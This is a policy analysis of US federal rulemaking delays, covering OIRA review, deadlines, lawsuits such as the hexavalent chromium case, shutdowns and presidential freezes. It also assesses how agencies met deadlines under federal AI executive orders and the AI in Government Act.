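OIRA has always been small for its task. It had the equivalent of 90 full-time employees in 1981, a low of 43 in 2015 and 55 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). A staff directory listed 62 people and ten vacancies in January 2025. About 21 of the 62 worked in branches that cover subjects such as health, transportation and natural resources, although another 21 were in the administrator's office or had no listed branch. Staff must also approve the forms and surveys that agencies send to the public, and more than 1,000 can be under review at once.

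Average review times don't follow staffing closely from year to year. OIRA had its fewest employees in 2015, but the average review that year was 49 days shorter than in 2013. In 2020 it completed 669 reviews, far more than in 2013, and they were much shorter, averaging 70 days. These figures don't contradict Bolton and colleagues, who compared thousands of individual reviews, because a yearly average mixes the effects of staffing, politics and old backlogs. The number of completed reviews is also a poor measure of workload, because it falls when the office slows down.

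The staffing effect that Bolton and colleagues found still makes only a limited difference to a rule's whole timetable. Since 2011, the yearly average review time has ranged from 58 to 137 days. Even if staffing explained all of that variation, two reviews at the slow end would take only about five months longer than two at the fast end.

A vacancy at the head of OIRA is a separate problem from short staffing. The Senate confirmed President Clinton's first nominee to run the office about four months after the inauguration, based on the dates in Yale Journal on Regulation's *When Might President Trump Nominate an OIRA Administrator?*, and more recent presidents have treated the nomination as less urgent. But an acting administrator wrote the October 2025 memo, so the office can evidently change its procedures without a confirmed head.

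Staffing at the agency writing the rule probably matters more, since the agency does most of the work, but it is harder to measure. Bednar (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found that agencies' capacity to make policy varies more than people often assume. Forecasters should therefore look at the particular agency rather than the size of the federal workforce.

The number of deadlines an agency faces doesn't reliably predict how late its rules will be. Among the ten agencies with the most deadlines in Atherley's data, the EPA had 312 and the best record of meeting them, while the Department of Homeland Security had 67 and one of the worst. These counts don't reflect how many staff each agency had available to write rules.

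A sudden increase in work may be more informative. The Department of Health and Human Services had 529 deadlines, almost a fifth of the total. It met 63.5 percent of those due from 2005 to 2008, but only 35.8 percent of those due from 2009 to 2012, when it had to carry out much of the Affordable Care Act. The new law can't be the whole explanation, because the Department of Transportation's rate also fell, from 45.7 to 29 percent, and that department wasn't mainly responsible for either of the two big 2010 laws.

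The EPA's toxic air pollution program, which met only 6 percent of its deadlines, is a clearer case of overload.

### Do deadlines help, or are they too short?

Congress sets deadlines to make agencies work faster, and the deadlines seem to help a little. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies completed proposed rules sooner when they had a deadline, according to Atherley. Other researchers he cites found that agencies in a hurry did weaker analysis of a rule's effects.

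Stéphane Lavertu and Susan Webb Yackee reached an apparently opposite conclusion in their 2012 article *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*. According to Atherley, they argue that deadlines increase delay because agencies with deadlines set overly optimistic target dates and then miss them more often.

Both findings can be true. Suppose an agency plans to finish a rule with a statutory deadline in 12 months and takes 20. It plans to finish a similar rule without a deadline in 28 months and takes 30. The rule with the deadline took ten months less, but it finished eight months behind plan, while the other finished only two months behind. A researcher would conclude that the deadline had helped if they measured speed, but that it had hurt if they measured slippage.

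The slippage effect may also not be universal, since Groseclose found no such difference at the EPA. Either way, forecasters have no reason to trust an agency's target date more when it matches the statutory deadline.

Bertelli and Doherty put more weight on politics. They found that agencies frequently missed the statutory deadline but often still issued the rule before the next major election. They argue that compliance depends on whether the rule is politically feasible, and that the deadline alone is a weaker guide.

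Deadlines also affect whether a rule appears at all. In *From Legislation to Regulation*, Yackee and Yackee matched more than forty years of statutes to the rules that several agencies issued under them. Agencies were more likely to issue a rule if Congress made it mandatory or set a deadline. But the difference between mandatory and optional rules was smaller than one might expect, and agencies issued nothing in a large minority of cases where Congress had clearly required a rule. A forecast for an overdue rule should therefore include some chance that it is never issued.

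Congress may attach deadlines to harder rules, which would bias all such comparisons. Rules with deadlines would look slow because they are hard, and researchers would underestimate how much the deadlines helped. In Atherley's data, agencies missed periodic reviews and procedural limits only about five percentage points less often than direct mandates, even though reviews and limits recur and so should be easier to meet. This is a crude test because some periodic reviews are difficult too, but it suggests that the difficulty of new rules is not the main reason for missed deadlines.

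The case that Congress allows too little time is stronger. Atherley found a "surprising number" of deadlines that required action within two years. At the average speed, an agency with a one-year deadline would finish 135 to 235 days late even if it had a complete proposal ready on the day the law passed. A two-year deadline would leave only 130 to 230 days to draft the proposal and get it through White House review.

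Atherley did not analyze how long each deadline allowed, so we can't tell from his data how many were impossible to meet at normal speed. He accepted that Congress was partly to blame but doubted that it was entirely to blame, because compliance varied so much from year to year. He also pointed out that agencies met nearly 80 percent of court deadlines. But judges and litigants often set those dates after an agency has had years to work on the rule, and sometimes with the agency's agreement. Agencies may do better with court deadlines because they obey courts more readily, because those deadlines are more realistic, or both.

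### Which causes should move a forecast most?

A forecast should depend most on how much time the statute allows. Economically significant rules take 2.4 years on average, so a one-year deadline for such a rule makes a long delay very likely. If Congress allows three years or more, the 54 percent base rate for direct mandates is probably too pessimistic.

The next factor is the workload of the office writing the rule. If the same staff must produce dozens of rules under one law, both the chance of lateness and the likely length of the delay should rise sharply. If they have only one new rule to write, general reports of federal understaffing should affect the forecast much less.

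White House review should affect the expected length of a delay more than the chance of one. Before a draft reaches OIRA, a forecaster can allow about 80 days for each review. That allowance should grow when the office is short of staff or has a large backlog, but usually by weeks or a few months. If a draft has been there longer than the 120-day limit, the forecast should lengthen much more, because some rules held that long stay there for years.

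Public comments should usually change a forecast less than White House review or short staffing. Extending the comment period adds a known number of days, and a high comment count is weak evidence of delay by itself. A new proposal after the comments close should change the forecast more, because the agency then has to repeat much of the process.

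## What do lawsuits, government shutdowns and changes of leadership do to the timetable?

A change of leadership can alter a rule's timetable more than a lawsuit or a shutdown can, because a new president can freeze an unfinished rule for months or drop it altogether. A shutdown usually delays a rule by a few weeks. A lawsuit over a missed deadline can force an agency to issue a stalled rule, though often only after years. Courts can also suspend or strike down a finished rule when someone sues to challenge it.

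### Suits to force out a late rule

Under the APA, judges can compel a late agency to act only if the law requires that specific action, as the Supreme Court held in 2004. Whether anyone can sue can therefore depend on a statute's exact wording. The Congressional Research Service describes two suits that failed on this point. In one, the law said the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a plan to protect certain fish, so nobody could force the department to write it. In the other, the Interior Department had to "continue to review" its environmental procedures, and the judges held that it had no duty to finish the review, even after more than six years.

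If the law requires a rule but sets no deadline, most courts weigh six factors to decide whether the agency's delay is unreasonable. The first and most important is how long the agency has taken, judged by a "rule of reason". Judges also consider any timetable Congress gave, whether the delay endangers health or only economic interests, the agency's other priorities, and how badly the delay harms the people affected. Under the sixth factor, a delay can be unreasonable even if the agency did not act in bad faith.

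The results of lawsuits over late rules are hard to predict. One survey of decisions found that courts usually set the limit at several years, and often considered delays of more than two or three years unreasonable. Courts allow less delay when health is at risk. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took three years over a rule on the toxic gas ethylene oxide, a court gave it 30 days to publish a proposal. A court might not intervene if a purely economic rule were equally late.

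Plaintiffs have a better chance if the agency has missed a statutory deadline. According to Sylvester, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits have joined the Tenth in automatically ordering the agency to act in such cases, while the Eighth weighs several factors first, as the D.C. Circuit does. Wu calls automatic orders an outlier position, although three appeals courts now issue them. But the D.C. Circuit has unusual influence because many statutes send challenges to agency action there, often exclusively. A forecaster should therefore check which court would hear a case before assuming that a missed deadline will lead to an order.

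A deadline in an executive order gives plaintiffs almost no basis for a lawsuit. Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, explains that the president is not an agency under the APA and that courts generally cannot enforce executive orders. Many orders also include a standard disclaimer that they create no enforceable rights. If an agency misses a president's deadline for an AI rule, the pressure to finish has to come from the White House.

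Sylvester notes that a plaintiff must also have a concrete injury to sue, and that a general wish to see the law obeyed is not enough. Members of Congress usually can't sue either, according to Atherley. These limits could matter for AI rules, since the companies with the clearest financial stake may prefer the delay. In other fields, advocacy groups sue routinely. Mastrodimos cites a GAO count of 141 suits over endangered-species deadlines between 2005 and 2015, covering 1,441 species.

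A successful suit can also delay other rules. In March 2017, two federal judges in Washington ordered the EPA to finish work on 33 categories of air pollution sources by dates between December 2018 and June 2020. When another group sued over nine more overdue EPA rules, the agency had already committed its staff to the first 33. Court orders therefore speed up individual rules more reliably than they reduce an agency's total delay.

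The threat of a lawsuit may speed up some rules before anyone sues. According to Wu, Gersen and O'Connell found that statutory deadlines shortened rulemaking by about 100 days on average. Wu thinks deadlines work partly by increasing the risk of litigation. Judges can also hold officials in contempt, but very rarely do.

### The hexavalent chromium case

OSHA's rule on hexavalent chromium, a cancer-causing compound used in chrome plating and produced in stainless-steel welding, shows what a lawsuit can achieve and how long it can take. Public Citizen and a chemical workers' union petitioned for a stricter exposure limit in July 1993. OSHA refused to issue an emergency standard but agreed the existing limit was inadequate and promised a proposed rule by March 1995. The court's opinion in the later suit, *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (Becker, 2002), lists what happened to that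 date.

| When OSHA gave the date | Promised date for the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Reply to the petition | March 1995 |
| One month later | May 1995 |
| May 1995 | December 1995 |
| November 1995 | July 1996 |
| May 1996 | June 1997 |
| November 1996 | September 1997 |
| April 1997 | September 1998 |
| During the first lawsuit | September 1999 |
| November 1999 | June 2001 |
| November 2000 | September 2001 |
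| December 2001 | "To be determined" |

OSHA changed its date nine times, adding an average of almost nine months each time. The EPA dates that Groseclose studied slipped by almost six months at each revision. A forecaster who added one typical delay to OSHA's first date would have been years too early.

The first lawsuit, filed in 1997, failed. The judges accepted that OSHA could set its own priorities, saw serious questions about the evidence on cancer risk, and relied on the agency's plan to publish a proposal by September 1999. OSHA repeated that date until April 1999 and then missed it. A large study published in August 2000 confirmed the cancer risk, but three months later OSHA postponed the proposal again.

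Public Citizen and another union sued again in spring 2002. At the hearing that November, OSHA's lawyer admitted that the rule might take another ten or twenty years, if it came at all. The judges had already decided against OSHA when it announced on 4 December that it was starting the rulemaking. They still published their opinion on 24 December because OSHA had no deadline. They also sent the two sides to mediation over the schedule.

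OSHA asked for more than four years to finish its hexavalent chromium rule and Public Citizen proposed two, according to Public Citizen's *Court Orders OSHA to Protect Workers From Hexavalent Chromium*. The mediator suggested about three. OSHA objected, but in April 2003 the court ordered it to issue a proposal by 4 October 2004 and a final rule by 18 January 2006. Atherley describes this as a settlement reached in late 2002, but the date is wrong and OSHA did not consent.

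OSHA asked the court for more time to publish its hexavalent chromium rule because its staff had helped with the response to Hurricane Katrina. The court granted six weeks on 17 January 2006, one day before the rule was due. EHS Today's *OSHA Gets Extension to Publish Hex Chrome Rule* (2006) reports that the new deadline was 28 February. GAO's *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2006) confirms that OSHA published the rule that day, which was 41 days after the deadline in the court's original order.

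The rule came out twelve and a half years after the petition, but only a little over three years after the court's opinion. The court's schedule saved at least a year compared with the one OSHA wanted, and perhaps many more compared with no lawsuit. The final rule still came about four years after the second suit. OSHA had no draft rule ready in 2002, so a suit over a nearly finished rule should lead to a final rule much sooner.

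### Why agencies meet more court deadlines

In Atherley's data, agencies met nearly 80 percent of court deadlines and 47 percent of statutory ones. The court figure is based on just under 600 deadlines, more than 500 of them at the Interior Department and the EPA. The table covers every office with at least ten court deadlines.

| Office | Court deadlines | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service (Interior) | 244 | 81% |
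| EPA, air and radiation | 179 | 90% |
| EPA, water | 67 | 87% |
| EPA, solid waste and emergency response | 31 | 94% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (Commerce) | 26 | 46% |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy (Energy) | 13 | 92% |

The types of case explain part of the gap. Interior's deadlines almost all concerned petitions to protect endangered species, and many of the EPA's concerned air-quality standards and reviews. Both agencies handle such work regularly and have dealt with the courts over it for years. Atherley suggests this long contact may have helped them coordinate.

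The EPA and Fish and Wildlife Service offices in the table met 85 percent of their court deadlines. But these two agencies also met about 64 percent of their statutory deadlines, which is unusually high. The difference of about 21 points is a fairer estimate of how much a court deadline improves compliance than the 33-point gap between the overall rates. It may still be too high, because agencies often have a head start on court deadlines.

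Agencies with little experience of court deadlines seem to meet a much smaller share of them. The six offices in the table met 469 of their 560 deadlines, or 84 percent. The overall rate is just below 80 percent, so all the other offices together can have met only about ten of their 40 or so. This calculation is rough because Atherley's totals are rounded, but it is a strong reason not to apply the 80 percent rate to an agency facing its first court deadline for an AI rule.

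Extensions also make the record look better. Atherley counts the chromium rule as a success because OSHA met the extended February deadline, and he doesn't mention the original January deadline. He uses only the latest Agenda entry for each rule, which could hide other extensions in the same way. The 80 percent rate is best read as the share of rules that met the last deadline the court allowed.

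### Suits against a finished rule

Opponents often sue as soon as an agency publishes a rule, but a lawsuit does not by itself stop the rule from taking effect. OSHA's chromium rule took effect on 30 May 2006, with later start dates for some provisions, according to the machinists' union notice *OSHA Amends Standards for Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (IAM). A metal-finishing trade group had challenged the rule and settled that October in return for a minor amendment, which took effect on 29 November, according to OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006). Public Citizen and the steelworkers' union challenged the exposure limit and lost in February 2009, according to ISHN's *U.S. Appeals Court upholds OSHA's hex chrome PEL* (2009), almost three years after the rule took effect.

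The effective date moves only if someone suspends the rule. Under the APA, an agency can postpone the date while a court considers a challenge, and the court can postpone it if necessary to prevent irreparable harm. The Securities and Exchange Commission suspended its climate disclosure rule in April 2024 because of lawsuits, less than a month after adopting it. A year later, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule in court. The suspension had no fixed end date, so a forecaster could not add a set number of days to the original effective date.

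A court can also strike down a rule entirely. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from moving to a competitor, was due to take effect on 4 September 2024. A federal judge in Texas set it aside on 20 August, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025, so the ban never took effect. If Congress had required the rule, the agency would have had to write a new one. Courts can also leave a rule in place and delay only its enforcement, as a California judge did in 2023 with privacy rules that a state agency had finished late.

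Rushing to meet a statutory deadline can make a rule easier to challenge in court. Wu found 103 federal appeals cases that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual test for whether a rule is arbitrary, and only two suggested that judges might be more lenient because the agency had hurried. An agency that skips part of its analysis to publish on time could therefore lose the rule in court and finish later than if it had missed the deadline.

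Forecasters should estimate a rule's publication date and effective date separately, because a lawsuit filed after publication can still keep the rule from binding anyone. The risk is greatest for rules that are costly and legally novel, as many AI rules are likely to be, because the affected companies have more reason to sue and better arguments.

### Government shutdowns

A shutdown begins when Congress fails to renew an agency's funding. By law, most unfunded staff may then do only work that protects life or property, which seldom includes writing rules. The Federal Register also publishes little from unfunded agencies. Statutory deadlines stay the same unless Congress changes them.

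The shutdown of 2018–19 lasted 35 days and halted most rulemaking at agencies such as the EPA and the Departments of Transportation and Commerce, but the Departments of Health, Labor and Energy already had funding for the year. OIRA had no funding, which could delay significant rules even at funded agencies.

On 11 December 2018, the EPA and the Army announced a proposed new definition of the waters that federal law protects. It did not appear in the Federal Register until 14 February 2019, 65 days later, and the agencies had to postpone a public hearing planned for January. Publication normally takes some time, so the shutdown probably accounts for about five or six of those nine weeks.

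The shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, and affected most of the government, but some work on rules continued. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, issued its annual rule on doctors' pay on 31 October, about the usual date. Its rule on hospital outpatient payments followed on 21 November, roughly three weeks later than usual. The agency had a strong reason to prioritize both rules because it must publish them before payments change each January. A new AI rule with no such annual deadline could lose the full six weeks.

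Funding lapsed again for part of the government from 31 January to 3 February 2026, too briefly to affect most rules. A longer lapse began on 14 February but involved only the Department of Homeland Security. A shutdown at one department has little effect on an AI rule unless that department is writing it.

Even a long shutdown is short compared with the typical delay. A 43-day shutdown is about 11 percent as long as Gersen and O'Connell's average delay of 386 days, and 6 percent as long as a two-year delay. The average White House review also became slightly shorter in 2025 despite the shutdown, although that average excludes reviews still under way at the end of the year.

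Agencies sometimes blame shutdowns for delays much longer than the shutdowns themselves. OSHA told the court that shutdowns, budget cuts and new duties under a 1996 small-business law had slowed its work on chromium. The two shutdowns of 1995–96 lasted 26 days in total, but between November 1995 and May 1996 OSHA pushed back its target date for the proposal by eleven months. The shutdowns can explain about one of those months, plus any time the staff needed to catch up.

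A shutdown matters most when a rule is nearly finished. A 43-day stoppage would make a rule about a month late if the agency had expected to publish it ten days before the deadline, but it would hardly change the forecast for a rule already heading for an 18-month delay. Forecasters can reasonably add the length of the shutdown plus two or three weeks for the backlog.

### Freezes by new presidents

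New presidents usually freeze unfinished rules on their first day in office. In 2001, hours after George W. Bush's inauguration, his chief of staff Andrew Card told agencies not to publish any rule without approval from a Bush appointee, to withdraw rules awaiting publication, and to delay published rules that had not yet taken effect. O'Connell (2008), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, notes that Card exempted rules with statutory or court deadlines and asked independent commissions to comply voluntarily.

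These freezes typically delay effective dates by 60 days, but waiting for a new appointee can take much longer. OSHA had no presidential appointee in charge until 3 August 2001, 195 days after the inauguration, and it told the court it could not begin setting new priorities until then. The chromium rule had no statutory or court deadline at the time, so the exemption did not apply. In December OSHA stopped setting a target date for the rule.

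President Trump ordered a similar freeze on 20 January 2025, the same day he revoked the 2023 executive order on AI. His budget office could exempt urgent rules, including those with statutory or court deadlines. Eleven days later he ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one they issued. That requirement gives an agency more work before it can issue a new rule and another reason not to start one, but it does not override a deadline set by Congress.

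In February 2025 Trump also told agencies to look for rules they considered unlawful or too burdensome, and in April he told them to repeal clearly unlawful ones without public comment where the law allowed it. Like OIRA's shorter review limits, these policies favor repeals over new requirements, so a forecaster should know whether an AI rule is a repeal or a new requirement before applying a general rate of delay.

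The EPA proposed in August 2025 to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and completed the repeal in February 2026. That took a little over six months, including the 43-day shutdown. O'Connell found that the EPA averaged 622 days from proposal to final rule in the two decades to 2003. An agency can evidently move much faster than its average when the White House makes a rule a priority.

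### Rushed rules and withdrawals

An outgoing administration has a strong reason to finish its rules before it leaves. A new president's appointees can usually withdraw an unfinished proposal for any reason and without public comment, but repealing a finished rule generally requires a new proposal and another comment period.

O'Connell used Unified Agenda data from 1983 to 2003 to test whether agencies rush to finish rules before a president leaves office. She compared how many rules ten agencies finished between 1 November and 19 January of each year. After allowing for factors such as party control, her estimate implies that the agencies finished about 42 percent more rules in a president's last such period than in others (95 percent confidence interval about 18 to 72 percent). Only three presidents left office during those years, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

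Independent commissions showed no clear increase in finished rules at the end of a presidency, except George H. W. Bush's. Under President Clinton, cabinet departments finished slightly more rules just after the 1994 election, in which Republicans won control of Congress, than in his last months in office. An incoming hostile Congress may push agencies to finish rules, much as an incoming hostile president does.

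Cabinet departments withdrew the most unfinished rules in 1995, after the change in Congress, and in 2001 and 2002, after the change of president. In O'Connell's statistical model, agencies withdrew about twice as many rules after a change of party in Congress, although the result was only just statistically significant. The model showed no clear effect from a change of party in the White House, but an effect can't be ruled out because the data include only two such changes and the estimate is very imprecise.

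A new administration sometimes ends a proposal quickly. In August 1992 the Transportation Department proposed looser limits on truck drivers' hours and received almost 68,000 comments and petition signatures. The Clinton administration withdrew the proposal two weeks after taking office. Treating such a rule as merely late would be misleading, because the new administration did not intend to finish it.

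Rushing one rule can delay another. OSHA told the court that in 1999 and 2000 it had devoted most of its rulemaking staff to a rule on workplace injuries from repetitive or awkward movements, so that it could finish before Clinton left office. This took two years of staff time away from the chromium rule. The injury rule went from proposal to final rule in less than a year, but Congress and President Bush cancelled it within months under a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn recent regulations.

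O'Connell also cites her work with Gersen showing that rules take longer if party control of the White House or Congress changes after the proposal comes out, so the date of the proposal matters. If an agency proposes a rule in mid-2027 and needs 600 days to finish it, it will finish close to the January 2029 change of president, and the forecast should include a real chance of cancellation as well as a longer delay.

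### Do agencies choose when to be late?

Some delays may be deliberate. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter summarizes her study of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. She argues that agencies "fast-track" rules when the political climate is friendly and "slow-roll" them when it is hostile, hoping it will improve. By waiting, an agency can protect a rule that the president, Congress or the courts would probably overturn.

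Potter used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an unfinished rule is to be finished at each point in time. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to disagree with the agency. The complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern. Potter's study is stronger evidence than a handful of famous delays because it covers ordinary rules from many agencies.

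It is harder to show that the agencies were slow on purpose. A hostile White House can ask for more analysis during its review, and a hostile Congress can cut the agency's budget or demand documents. Either would slow a rule even if the agency's staff wanted to finish quickly. Political opposition is therefore a reason for forecasters to expect delay, whether or not the agency intends it.

Atherley, by contrast, found that agencies met more statutory deadlines in presidents' second terms. They met 65 percent in Clinton's second term and 61 percent in the first half of Obama's second term, and the rate also rose in George W. Bush's. One possible reason is that appointees have more experience by then. Another is that presidents often sign their largest laws early, so the hardest deadlines fall in the first term, as many of those from the Affordable Care Act and Dodd-Frank did.

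Not all of the agencies with the most deadlines fit the second-term pattern. The EPA met 76 percent of its deadlines in Clinton's second term, 48 percent in Bush's first and 65 percent in his second. Its rate then fell to 40 percent in Obama's first term and 29 percent in the first half of his second. The Department of Transportation's rate stayed at about 46 percent under both Clinton and Bush. The data cover only three presidents, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

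The second-term pattern is especially weak evidence for Trump's second term, which did not directly follow his first. He took over from a president of the other party in January 2025 and began with a regulatory freeze, as presidents usually do in a first term. So the pattern is no reason to raise the odds that an AI rule due before 2029 will arrive on time. The administration's attitude to the particular rule is a better guide.

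## How have US federal deadlines on AI been kept?

Federal agencies have an uneven record on AI deadlines. They missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act of 2020, reported meeting every 90-day deadline in President Biden's 2023 order, and missed three of the four fixed dates in President Trump's order of December 2025. Nearly all of these deadlines were for memos, plans and reports. The Commerce Department's two best-known attempts to write binding AI rules were cancelled before companies had to comply.

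### The first orders and the AI in Government Act

The first systematic check covered three measures from Trump's first term. Executive Order 13859, issued in February 2019, dealt with AI research, technical standards and the government's approach to regulation. Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act, both from December 2020, dealt with the government's own use of AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) split the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried out each one.

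They could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Their detailed results put the share at about 27 percent, though the numbers contain an error. The text gives 11 requirements implemented, seven not implemented by the deadline and 26 unconfirmed, a total of 44, but the percentages in the summary table fit 45 exactly. The table's headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" also seem to be switched. As printed, the table shows agencies implementing two-thirds of the Act's requirements, while the text says they missed every one that had a deadline. Switching the headings back gives these counts.

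| Measure | Verified | Unconfirmed | Not done by the deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

The 26 unconfirmed requirements were not necessarily late. Some had no deadline, such as Executive Order 13960's expectation that agencies take part in interagency groups on trustworthy AI. An agency could do this without leaving any public record. Agencies may also have met some deadlines without announcing it.

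At least three of the 12 verified requirements were also late. A report on cloud computing for AI research came out about 16 months late. A memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget on how agencies should regulate AI was about 15 months late. The order allowed 180 days, which ended on 10 August 2019, and the memo was issued on 17 November 2020. A request for public comments on access to government data was about two months late. With the seven requirements that agencies had not carried out, that makes at least ten missed deadlines. The study can't be used to calculate a rate of lateness, because nobody knows how many of the other 35 requirements were late or could have been.

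Two requirements are easier to judge because agencies had to publish the results by a set date. Under the first, regulatory agencies had until May 2021 to post plans for how they would approach AI. Eighteen months later, Lawrence and colleagues found plans from only five of 41 agencies, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. The researchers estimated the total of 41 because the order didn't list the agencies it covered and the responsible committee didn't answer their inquiry.

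Agencies also had to publish lists of their AI uses by March 2022. By that November, between 47 and 78 percent had not done so, depending on which agencies the researchers counted. The lowest figure covers only agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI, so they had something to list. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted a list or an explanation, which suggests that publicity can prompt agencies to act on a missed deadline.

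The researchers blame a lack of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They add that agencies may put less effort into an order they don't expect to last. Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed after losing the 2020 election, has the lowest share of verified requirements, but many of its requirements are also vague.

### The budget office's overdue guidance

Compliance with the statute was worse than with either order, although a president can't revoke a statute. The government's personnel office had until May 2021 to plan a new job category for AI specialists, and until July 2022 to create the category and estimate how many specialists each agency needed. OMB had until October 2021 to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and agencies had until April 2022 to publish plans for following it. None of this had happened by November 2022.

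The Act is only weak evidence that agencies are worse at meeting AI deadlines than other deadlines. Agencies missed all four deadlines, compared with the 54 percent miss rate that Atherley found for direct mandates. If each deadline had a 54 percent chance of being missed, independently of the others, agencies would miss all four about 9 percent of the time. But these misses were linked, because agencies couldn't plan to follow guidance that didn't exist, and the personnel office's later tasks built on its own overdue plan. The four misses are closer to two independent failures, which would both happen about 29 percent of the time.

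In May 2023 the White House promised draft guidance that summer, but OMB didn't publish the draft until 1 November. The final version was still to come on 21 February 2024, according to *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), an assessment by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OMB issued it on 28 March 2024, about 29 months after the Act's deadline. That is longer than the average delay for a late rule, even though guidance doesn't need a comment period.

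The same document met a later deadline exactly. Biden's order of October 2023 gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's use of AI, and OMB issued it on the 150th day, 28 March 2024. The document would therefore count as a success in a dataset of deadlines from executive orders, but as one of the longest AI delays in a dataset of deadlines from statutes. OMB had a head start on the order's deadline, since it published its draft two days after Biden signed the order. Agencies often have a similar head start on court deadlines.

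### Biden's order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained by far the largest set of federal AI deadlines. Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements. In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed 29 actions, which the researchers matched to 31 requirements. Of these, 21 were due within 90 days, by 28 January, and the White House claimed that all 21 were complete.

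Using evidence public by 8 February, Stanford HAI verified that 11 of the 21 tasks were complete and found eight in progress. For the other two, the researchers found nothing conclusive beyond the White House's own statement. They counted the complete and in-progress tasks together and reported a success rate of 90 percent. A forecaster estimating whether a task will be finished by its deadline should start from the 52 percent that were verifiably complete.

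The true share was probably higher than 52 percent. The researchers marked a task "in progress" if agencies had done only part of it, if the extent of progress was unclear, or if it required continuing work. The State Department, for instance, had started a pilot program to renew visas inside the United States, but the order also required it to keep enough appointments available for AI experts. For security reasons, the Department of Homeland Security didn't publish details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, which may have been finished on time.

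Even 52 percent is well above the 27 percent for the earlier measures. The comparison favors Biden's order, because all 21 tasks had deadlines and the White House had already declared them complete. Many of the early steps were also easy. Agencies set up two task forces and published seven requests for information or comments, none of which required settling a difficult policy question. But Stanford HAI also credited the order's clearer definitions, named responsibilities and timelines, and pressure from Congress and the press after the poor results of 2022.

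Another 48 deadlines fell in the next 90 days. The White House reported in April, July and October 2024 that agencies had completed every action on schedule, more than 100 by the order's first anniversary. These were the administration's own counts, and the 90-day check is a reason to treat them cautiously. Still, some of the most important documents appeared on the day they were due. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guidance on the risks of generative AI on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline.

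Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If the White House and Stanford counts are comparable, fewer than 50 of the 150 requirements were unfinished, and some of those had no deadline. The revocation cancelled the unfinished requirements, so they don't count as late. It left completed work in place, including OMB's guidance. On 23 January, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the guidance, until 24 March. OMB issued the replacement on 3 April, ten days late.

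### Binding rules on developers and chip exports

Executive Order 14110 also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, security and safety tests. In January 2024 the White House listed this as done, because the department had used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to demand information from companies. Stanford HAI rated it as in progress, because the department hadn't revealed what it had asked for or received.

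A standing rule took much longer. On 11 September 2024, 227 days after the order's deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting for companies that planned to train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or to run very large computing clusters. Comments closed on 11 October, 101 days before Trump took office and revoked the order. At the average pace of 500 to 600 days from proposal to final rule, the bureau would have finished between January and May 2026, at least a year after he took office.

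Commerce was quicker to propose a related rule, which would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models. The order gave it the same 90 days. The deadline fell on a Sunday, and the proposal appeared in the Federal Register on Monday, one day late. The rule still wasn't final almost a year later, when Trump revoked the order. The order had set a date for the proposal, which Commerce could control, and that date was little help in predicting when companies would have to comply.

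The Bureau of Industry and Security had no deadline for issuing its chip export rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries and exports of the most capable models. The bureau issued it as an interim final rule, without first proposing it or taking public comments, so it took effect on 13 January, a week before Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the bureau, now under Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

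That rule had been legally in effect for four months when it was cancelled, but most of its requirements had not yet begun to apply, so whether it was cancelled before it took effect depends on the date used. A forecaster who predicted only when the rule would be published or take effect could have been right about the date but wrong about whether companies would ever have to follow it.

The change of president affected both the reporting rule and the chip rule more than any deadline did. OMB's memos faced the same risk, but agencies could finish them within months and use them for about a year before a new president replaced them.

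### The missed dates of March 2026

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is meant to stop states from regulating AI in ways that conflict with federal policy. It set four fixed deadlines. The Justice Department met the earliest, which allowed 30 days, by creating a task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the task force's job is to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. The department could create the task force without deciding which laws to challenge.

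The other three items were due on 11 March, but all were still missing on 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*. The order's proposal for a federal AI law, which had no deadline, came out in March as a four-page list of priorities.

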